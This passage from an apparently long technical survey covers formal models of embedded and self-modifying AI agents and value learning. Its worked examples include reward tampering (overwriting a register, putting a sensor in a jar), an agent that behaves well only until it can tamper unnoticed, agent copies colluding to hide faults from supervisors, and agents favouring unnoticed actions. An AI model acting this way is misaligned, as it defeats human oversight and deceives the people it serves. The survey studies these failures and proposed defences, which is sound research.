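Everitt and colleagues give their agent a special kind of action for changing its policy or goal. In a physical machine, a rewrite is an ordinary event, a change in the contents of some memory chips that the agent, an engineer or a stray particle can cause. AIXI's definition does not allow for such events.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. AIXI's policy is fixed outside the world, and nothing that happens in the world can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who watches a screen and presses buttons without believing the game is simulating them.

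*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per visit in a safe room. In a radioactive room, scrubbing earns 0.9 and dropping its tools earns 0, but radiation makes it drop them 40% of the time, so a visit earns 0.54 on average. A robot running AIXI correctly learns from its record what each action earns. But it plans its next action instead of predicting it, so it expects to scrub next time and keeps going back to the radioactive room.

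A definition of self-improvement cannot be based on the AIXI model. Self-improvement requires that one policy replace another, and that the two be compared by how well each would do. In every future AIXI considers, the same optimal policy chooses its actions, so it cannot compare the code it runs with code that might replace it.

### The environment computes the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), published a year after the same researchers' paper on the delusion box, removes the separation between agent and world in two steps. It first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines which policy it gets. At this stage, an outside computer of unlimited power still runs the code. The second step removes that computer and lets the environment do the agent's computing, so the agent has only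 as much time and memory as its surroundings provide.

Separate actions and percepts are no longer necessary, because the environment can write any information directly into the agent's memory. What remains is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, where πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the world at step t, code and data together. A transition law ρ gives the probability of each next policy, and a utility function u scores the sequence so far. The value of a sequence is

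V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the discount weights γₜ add up to 1. The optimal agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of at most l bits. Orseau and Ring describe l as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use. The limit applies only to the initial program, which may grow once the environment runs it.

Self-improvement is now an ordinary consequence of running a program. Suppose two programs for the water plant fit within the limit. Program A never changes and has a utility of 0.7 throughout. Program B has a utility of 0.5 while it rewrites itself. After that it has 0.9 if the rewrite works and 0 if it fails. The rewriting period carries 20% of the total weight. If the rewrite fails with probability 0.1, B is worth

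0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.748,

so B is the optimal agent. If it fails with probability 0.2, B is worth only 0.676, and A is optimal.

B does not have to prove that its successor is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids self-reference because it calculates the value of each program and selects the one with the highest value, which may or may not reason about itself.

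Their example is an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the optimal agent may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid them.

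### Whose utility and whose transition law

Orseau and Ring claim that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence in our world. It describes these builders' situation better than AIXI does. Builders write a finite program, start it on a physical machine, and have to accept whatever the world then turns it into. The equation allows for limited resources, outside interference and the agent's destruction.

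But the definition represents what these people want only through the function u. Like the earlier definitions, it does not specify u, so even an agent that only protects its heart can be optimal.

The definition also leaves open the transition law ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest thinking of it as a universal prior biased by whatever people know, but would also accept an accurate model of the real world. The definition doesn't specify which to use, and the choice can change which agent is optimal. At the water plant, B is better than A only if its rewrite fails less than one time in six. If the engineers put the probability of failure at 0.1 and it is really 0.3, B is better under their ρ, but A is better under an accurate one.

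AIXI contains its prior and updates it. In Orseau and Ring's definition, ρ and u belong to whoever evaluates the programs, and the program that scores best need not contain either. They write that only processes such as the programmers who define the initial program exercise "genuine choice". People may still correct the program later, since they are part of the environment that ρ describes. Whether the definition favours a program that accepts their corrections depends on u.

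An environment that contains the agent's code can also reward that agent differently from all others. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts in. However, they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The equation defines which program is best but does not describe how such a program would work.

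### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter instead change AIXI as little as possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggested treating the agent's own actions as random variables under a universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal mixture to predict the alternating sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis has to account for both.

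The agent still plans its actions, but an action is now evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. One assigns probability 0.9 to the agent opening the valve at the water plant, and the other assigns it 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates opening the valve, it gives the first hypothesis odds of 9 to 1. AIXI would leave the odds even, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions.

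A Bayesian predictor is sure to learn the truth if it gives the truth some weight at the start, but joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include its own behavior. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no algorithm's successive guesses converge to AIXI's actions, and joint AIXI is likewise harder to compute than the programs it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

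In the test case, the agent's action is 0 or 1, and the world returns the same number as the reward. Some sequence of actions still prevents the joint mixture from learning this rule. Along that sequence, the probability it assigns to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. If this number is 0.9, then after 66 such failures the mixture's probability for the whole reward sequence is below 0.001, and it tends to zero as the failures continue. AIXI's usual mixture cannot fail this way, because if it gives the copying world a weight of 0.001, the probability of the correct rewards never falls below 0.001, whatever the actions.

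The harmful sequence of actions cannot be computable. An agent that always chose 1 would collect the maximum reward and produce a computable history, which the joint mixture would learn to predict.

Normalization, which divides each of the mixture's probabilities by their sum, repairs the failure in deterministic worlds. Suppose the mixture gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, with 0.399 missing. After division by 0.601, the correct reward has a probability of 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic world that keeps producing percepts, the normalized probability of the correct percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions. So in the copying world, the original mixture does not come to give the wrong reward a high probability. Any probability not given to the correct reward is missing altogether, and an agent that equates missing probability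 with death would treat it as a risk of dying.

Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to worlds with random percepts, though the question is open. They also have no result for the actions joint AIXI would choose on its own. Joint AIXI may never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable worlds. The copying world has about the simplest possible link between an agent's actions and its percepts. The theory has no guarantee even there, so it cannot yet support one for an agent that rewrites its own code.

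### An oracle for programs that use it

Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses to include the agent. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call it a "pretty fundamental flaw" that AIXI's environments cannot contain systems as powerful as AIXI.

The obstacle is self-reference. If a program could always find out whether it was more likely to output A or B, it could output the less likely one and make the answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Given a number p and a program that may itself consult the oracle, the oracle answers yes if the probability that the program outputs A is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may randomise.

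Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting A is above 1/2, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output A, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomise.

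Reflective AIXI considers every world that a program with access to this oracle can produce. Its own optimal policy is also such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent itself or another agent like it. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) describes other agents as a "non-distinguished part" of such an environment. When these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

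*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes the oracle more plausible by showing that an algorithm can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close it is. The theory also assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents such as people, but sensible for one agent that models both itself and its environment. The real world does not have to use the oracle, because the agent's hypotheses still include every computable world.

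### Self-AIXI and trust in its own future actions

Self-AIXI learns to predict its future behavior from its past behavior. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives it one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its predicted self will choose all later actions. It then adds this action to the record from which it predicts itself. Its predictions come to include its earlier improvements, and the next step improves on the predicted behavior, so planning one step ahead can gradually have the effect of planning many steps ahead.

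In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. They did not construct a set of policies that satisfies this assumption, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using a reflective oracle.

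The second assumption is that unusual actions do not lead to situations where the agent expects its later choices to be much further from optimal. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that it fails for mixtures based on a universal prior.

Wyeth illustrates the difficulty with the example of an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent assigns only a 40% probability to choosing to swim once it is in the water, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI plans jumping and swimming together, so it jumps.

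*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability ε. This agent performs close to optimally in the long run without the questionable assumptions. However, exploration is again dangerous in a world where mistakes are permanent.

An agent can also benefit from being uncertain about its own actions. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines a single mixture over actions and percepts, a reflective oracle and planning one step ahead. If it were the cleaning robot, it could learn that it drops its tools on 40% of its visits to the radioactive room, value a visit at 0.54 and stay out. The agent on the island has the same kind of doubt about its own actions, but without good reason. Wyeth considers this trade-off inherent, because an agent that plans all its future actions itself cannot learn that something else may change them.

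An agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing well might get the benefits of both designs. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent is nearly optimal but later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underrate actions it would not normally take. Demski and colleagues similarly had to assume that their agent knows, or overestimates, how well its future self will do.

### Universes that include the agent

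In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a "universe" is a hypothesis that describes an agent and its environment together. The paper's agents, like joint AIXI, have a single mixture over universes, but theirs must meet two conditions. It must give some weight to the actual universe, including the agent, and a probability above zero to every finite history. The first condition lets the agent learn to predict itself and its environment. The second ensures that it can work out what would follow from any action, including one it does not expect to take.

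A reflective oracle can satisfy the first condition. The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. When a program might never produce output, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to possible outputs arbitrarily, but the inductor leaves it unassigned. With the inductor, however, all agents have to use the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

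Because these agents treat their actions as evidence, they can cooperate in cases where they would defect under standard game theory. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other copy does. But if the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q for cooperating and 1 − 0.8q for defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above about 0.71. The calculation includes only the two copies' rewards, so they could use the same reasoning to cooperate in hiding faults from the people who supervise them.

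An agent that predicts itself correctly can still hold the dogmatic beliefs that are a problem for AIXI. The paper shows that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy look optimal to the agent following it and that experience never contradicts. The paper's agents understand that they are part of the universe, but its theory does not cover cases where an agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

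### Unlimited computation and self-improvement

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embedded agency. Its main limitation, which they call serious, is that it assumes unlimited computation. This makes it unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, which they leave as an open question.

Much of self-improvement means making better decisions with limited time and memory. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from faster code and, as Wyeth notes, doesn't need a calculator or a scratchpad either. Orseau and Ring's definition includes physical limits but gives no method for finding the best program within them.

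*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes that an agent with limited resources learn models of itself and its environment, and use both to evaluate possible improvements. This isn't circular, because the agent learns only approximate models. Such an agent would also have a reason to acquire computing resources, since they would make its calculations more accurate.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations. It uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behavior. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose a reference machine, but can't calculate the complexity without knowing how the environment computes.

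Wyeth thinks a rigorous theory of embedded agency "would basically have to solve everything except alignment", and hopes that alignment would follow from it. Orseau and Ring's equation gives little reason for this hope, because even someone who knew ρ exactly and could find the best program for any machine would still have to choose u.

### Reward as one more physical object

In AIXI's definition, reward is a symbol in the percept, with no physical location. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still takes the reward from the percept. But if the agent is a physical machine, its percept is the state of some part of the world, such as a register in its computer. The agent or something else can overwrite, copy or move that register, so a designer has to specify which physical object or event counts as reward.

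Suppose a program controls a plant that supplies a town with water. A sensor tests the water and sends the result to a register. The designers consider three utility functions. The first scores how often the register reads "clean", the second how often the sensor reports "clean", and the third how often the town's water is clean. The table gives the scores of three possible programs.

| Program | Register reads "clean" | Sensor reports "clean" | Town's water is clean |
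|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant well | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Keep the sensor in a jar of clean water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Overwrite the register | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each utility function selects a different program. An honest program gets the same score under all three, just as honest rewards fit both the distal and the proximal model. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. In this example, the jar affects the input, while overwriting the register replaces the result.

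Calling either of these reward tampering requires a distinction between the measuring device and what it measures. This distinction is not part of the physics, and Orseau and Ring note that even the boundary between an agent and its environment may quickly blur or disappear once the two interact.

The framework allows all three utility functions, because πₜ can cover the whole environment after the first step. In the cellular automaton, for example, utility could be the number of live cells anywhere on the grid. Live cells are easy to count because the grid's rules define them. To reward clean water, the designers would need a formula that identifies the town's water in a complete physical description of the world, including worlds the program has rearranged. For the transfer condition to hold, that formula must stay close to people's judgement in every world the program could bring about.

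The utility function in Orseau and Ring's equation is not stored anywhere in the world, so no program can overwrite it. But people searching for a good program have to estimate each program's utility by physical means, such as a trial run at a water treatment plant with a sensor that measures water quality. A program that keeps the sensor in a jar of clean water would do better in that trial than one that runs the plant well.

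## Agents that infer their utility function

Every definition so far needs somebody to write down the utility function. Several designs instead leave the agent uncertain about it and let the agent learn it from experience. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such an agent a value learner. It has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule P(u | h), which gives the probability that u is the right one after a complete history h. It chooses its action by

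a = arg max(a) Σ(h) P(h | past, a) Σ(u) P(u | h) u(h)

The outer sum is over the complete histories that could follow from the action, and the inner sum is over the candidate utility functions. AIXI uses the total reward instead of the inner sum, and Wyeth and Hutter's generalisation of AIXI uses a single fixed utility function.

A value learner can have a reason to seek correction. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the desk tidied or the papers left alone. The right choice has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0, so acting on a guess has an expected utility of 0.5. If asking reduces utility by 0.05 and the answer reveals what the owner wants, asking first has an expected utility of 0.95. A goal-preserving robot avoids asking because it judges the future by its present goal, whereas the value learner judges each future by what it will have learned by then.

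According to Dewey, such an agent can learn any utility function if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. They do this by specifying the rule P(u | h), which requires a set of candidate utility functions, a prior over them, and a likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of evidence if a given candidate were right.

### A tie that data cannot break

Suppose operators send an agent a signal whenever its work satisfies them. The agent has two hypotheses about what is valuable: that people are satisfied, or that the signal is sent. Like Cohen and colleagues' distal and proximal models of reward, these hypotheses fit all the data equally well as long as the operators send the signal honestly.

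Honest work scores 0.8 under both. Tampering with the signal scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second. If the agent gives the second hypothesis probability p, its options are worth

honest work: 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p = 0.8

tampering: 0 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = p

The agent tampers exactly when p is above 0.8. Honest signals are equally likely under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves p at its prior value however long the agent works honestly. Suppose the prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions. If "the signal is sent" is one bit shorter than "people are satisfied", p is 2/3 and the agent works honestly, but if it is three bits shorter, p is 8/9 and the agent tampers. The signal description may well be shorter, since it doesn't have to describe people.

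The agent tampers whenever p is above the score it would get for honest work, for example 0.6. A harder job lowers that score, which makes tampering more likely.

The operators could try to break the tie by telling the agent that a forged signal is worth nothing to them. The effect depends on the designer's likelihood, because a hypothesis about what is valuable makes no predictions until someone specifies how it affects what people say. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 0.9 to operators objecting to forgery if satisfaction is what counts, and 0.1 if the signal is. One objection then lowers p from 8/9 to 8/17, or about 0.47, and the agent works honestly. If the designer assigns the same probability in both cases, the objection leaves p at 8/9.

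Operators cannot infer p from the agent's behavior either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI that expects to tamper later may do its job well until then only to avoid suspicion.

### Steering the evidence

A value learner's actions affect the evidence it will receive, so it may choose an action because of what that action will lead it to conclude. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function a reward of 1, because a banker's goals are easier to achieve.

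If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A riggable process can lead an agent to take actions that lower the reward under every function it is considering. Suppose the father is at home but the child must travel to ask the mother. The trip lowers the reward from 10 to 8 under the banker function and from 1 to −1 under the doctor function. The child still makes the trip, because it compares the 8 it would get under the banker function after asking the mother with the 1 it would get under the doctor function after asking the father.

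A process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function. This condition is too weak. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is meant to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

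Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a process that is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals which answer is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. The designer must still decide which facts determine the right reward function. Even in the child's case, that means defining "parent" and "answer" and deciding whether an answer given under pressure counts.

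### Valuing states of a learned model

Percepts are easy to falsify, so Hibbard proposed in 2012 that utility should depend on a model of the world that the agent infers from them. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history, by maximising P(h | q) × ρ(q), where the prior ρ favours short programs. It then averages utility over the internal states z that the model might have gone through:

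u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box allows, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent leaves its observations alone because it needs them to score well in the actual environment.

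Hibbard presents this as an example, not as a theorem about a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses nothing by falsifying them. A utility function over states can also reward tampering, because the sensor is part of the state. To avoid this, the function has to score the switch itself and ignore the sensor's reading of it.

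The human input now lies in matching the designer's descriptions to structures in the model. A learned model has no labels, and the designer writes the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard gives the example of a function that equals 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. The designer describes John Smith and his health with text, images or recordings, and an algorithm looks for matching structures in the model. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm is available and acknowledges that it may find no match. The algorithm could also pick the wrong structure, such as one that represents John Smith's medical file.

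A match can also fail later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to objects in its initial model, and which then adopts a better model without those objects. If the agent cares about temperature and its new model describes the world as moving atoms, physics can be used to define temperature in terms of those atoms, but no comparable theory exists for defining "a satisfied person" that way.

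Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair answer about prediction, but a model could predict every percept correctly and still have no part that corresponds to health.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent instead learns a model of human behavior and asks the simulated people, or for some of them their simulated parents or guardians, to rate the person's recent experience from 0 to 1. Designers no longer have to understand the model's internal structure, but they must decide whom to ask, how to combine the ratings, and whether a high rating means that something good happened, since a person who has been deceived may also give one.

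### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A person observes the state s and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent reads a reward r, which may differ from the one issued if the sensor has been tampered with.

The agent has two beliefs about reward. B(r | s) is the probability that it will read r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, which is the combined prior weight C(u) of all candidates with u(s) = r. The value of an action is

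V(a) = Σ(s,r,u) B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

This formula alone doesn't prevent tampering. When the agent reads r in state s, it keeps only the candidates that assign r to s, so the average value they assign to s is always r. The agent therefore maximises expected reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses the game and sets its sensor to read 1, the reading it created rules out the first function. Losing then has a value of 1, so the agent loses on purpose.

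Everitt and Hutter add a constraint: the agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state the action might lead to. The fixed sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain to read a 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to the true utility being 1. For permitted actions, they prove that the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ(s,u) B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward is no longer in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

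The agent can still learn. The constraint implies that its beliefs about utility must stay the same on average over the rewards it might read, but any particular reward can change them. Similarly, deciding to open a fridge should not change your estimate of how likely it is to contain milk, though seeing milk should. The constraint adapts a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015).

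The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that B and C agree wherever the sensor is intact and that at least one action is permitted. To show that the agent learns the true function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that it never tampers with the sensor by accident. They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states and ten candidate functions. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the other agent to choose only states with an intact sensor.

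The designer has to supply the candidate utility functions and a prior over them that is consistent with B, but doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the prior from the agent's reward predictions in a few states where the designer knows the sensor is intact. In their toy model, two well-chosen states were enough. For a real machine, someone has to vouch that the sensor is intact in those states, and the candidates have to include the right function.

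Everitt and Hutter also warn about a candidate utility function that scores the reward signal itself, since it fits every reward the agent reads, forged or not. They hope its prior weight will be too small to matter. In the example with two hypotheses, the exact constraint forbids tampering as long as p is below 1, because the agent is certain to read a reward of 1 after tampering but believes only with probability p that the true utility is 1. If a designer tolerates a mismatch of 0.05 between these probabilities, the agent may tamper once p reaches 0.95. Everitt and Hutter leave open how large a mismatch is safe.

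### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares such designs using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions to whatever they affect and on to its rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to a reward. This holds however capable the agent is, but the presence of a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

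In an ordinary reinforcement learner, one such chain runs through the stored reward function, because the agent's action can change the function that will score the next state. Current-reward-function optimization, which the paper traces to Schmidhuber, breaks this link. Let θₜ be the reward function stored at step t. At step k, the agent maximises

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

instead of

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

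If an agent scores future outcomes with its present utility function, replacing that function with one that always gives the maximum does not raise the total. Everitt and colleagues' realistic and ignorant agents both score outcomes this way, and differ only in whether they foresee how a changed function would affect their later actions. Anything these definitions include about human values is in the present function θₖ.

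This principle does not protect the function's inputs. To protect them, the paper generalises Hibbard's idea by computing reward from the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has observed. The method works if the reward function interprets that summary correctly and if observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

The paper also analyses two designs that learn the intended reward function. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended function as a hidden fact and people's actions or statements as evidence about it. Under assumptions like those for current-reward-function optimization, the agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but the paper notes it could include interrogating people by force. Because the agent never observes the intended function, it cannot learn from data how the evidence depends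 on it, so the designer has to specify this relationship, called the likelihood. A common choice assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose better actions more often. Evidence that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption.

The other design has the agent predict which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can learn to make this prediction if people update the function through a stable process, so the designer doesn't need to specify a likelihood. But somebody has to choose the safe policy, and the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy.

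*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses the principle of judging changes by current values to filter training data. When an experience has a reward that the agent's reward model did not predict, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both policies by the agent's current estimate of long-run reward, and keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

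In one test, an agent is supposed to move a box upward, but a faulty tile gives it a bonus of 5 if it keeps pushing the box down. The ordinary learner collects the bonus, while the filtered one keeps moving the box upward. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The filter needs initial data without any reward hacking, because otherwise the estimate cannot distinguish hacking from progress. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in copies of those worlds with the loophole removed, which requires knowing where the loophole is. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, since they rarely triggered the false reward. In a world where a bucket makes everything look like watered tomatoes, the researchers also gave the filter a world model that the bucket does not distort.

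Their guarantee has the same form as the transfer condition. If the estimate is within ε of the true value for both policies, keeping an experience lowers the true value by at most 2ε. These losses do not accumulate when the utility function is fixed, but here the estimate changes during training, so each accepted experience could lower the true value by another 2ε.

### Behavior does not determine values

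A designer who has to supply a likelihood cannot learn it from people's behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an AI that already knows what the person does in every situation cannot work out R from that knowledge alone.

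Consider an operator at the water plant who always replaces a clogged filter. Three descriptions fit this behavior perfectly:

- The operator wants clean water and plans well.
- The operator wants dirty water and always chooses the worst way to get it.
- The operator wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Any reward function fits any behavior when paired with a suitable planner. For example, an operator who cleans water could be described as wanting clean water and planning well, or as wanting dirty water and consistently choosing actions that defeat that goal. More observation doesn't help the AI choose between these descriptions, since it can already predict everything the operator does with either one. But an AI that accepted the second description would try to make the water dirty.

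Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description does not help either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra bits, so describing the operator as wanting dirty water is about as simple as describing them as wanting clean water. Descriptions that people find reasonable are likely to be more complex than the fixed routine, because they must separate a person's goals from many specific biases. These results hold for reasonable programming languages. Someone could contrive a language in which the right description is a single 0, but they would have to know the right description already.

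An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually choose what they believe is good for them. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

### Is inference the easier problem?

Researchers who favour value learning argue that a hand-written goal is likely to be wrong. Soares observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that formal specifications could fit intentions poorly. A system that treats its goal as uncertain can correct some mistakes as evidence arrives. Inference also divides into problems that people can work on separately, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three: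 identifying which values matter in a situation, estimating how much weight each person gives them, and combining the results across people.

Much of the recent progress concerns assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that these games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function rather than on the feedback it gets. Finding good strategies is generally intractable, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the person can reveal the goal in a single step. The person does this by choosing, from actions that serve the task equally well, one that shows the robot which goal is meant. Standard methods of inferring goals from behavior miss this signal. *Provably Optimal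 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for the person and the assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions.

All of this depends on an assumed relation between what people want and what they do. *AssistanceZero* states that solving an assistance game requires a model of how people respond to the assistant. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a robot that wrongly assumes people are rational can reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. If the robot models their irrationality correctly, their mistakes give it extra information about what they want.

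In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) objects that assuming a utility function and estimating it "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". The gap is that facts about what people choose do not imply what they ought to choose. Spizzirri also argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no utility function represents them completely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea that behavior reveals values to economic theory, and says that AI researchers have largely adopted it without considering alternatives.

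*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a single utility function records how much people value an outcome but not why. At the water plant, an AI might learn that the operator values clean filters without learning that they matter because they protect the town's health. The AI would then keep replacing filters even after a better treatment had made them unnecessary.

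The critics are right that people must supply some link between evidence and values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports them. But supplying that link may be easier than writing the whole utility function. The assumption that people object more often when something goes against their values is short and applies to many people and tasks, and designers can check it in cases where everyone agrees on the answer. Spizzirri's objection is also limited to specifications that people no longer revise.

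Collecting more data does not correct a mistaken link between evidence and utility. Suppose a designer's likelihood makes silence twice as probable when people approve of an action as when they disapprove. If the operators are silent ten times because they haven't noticed what the agent is doing, the agent's odds that they approve rise by a factor of 1,024. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions that nobody will notice, because it expects silence to make those actions look better.

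## Self-rewriting accepted by tests instead of proofs

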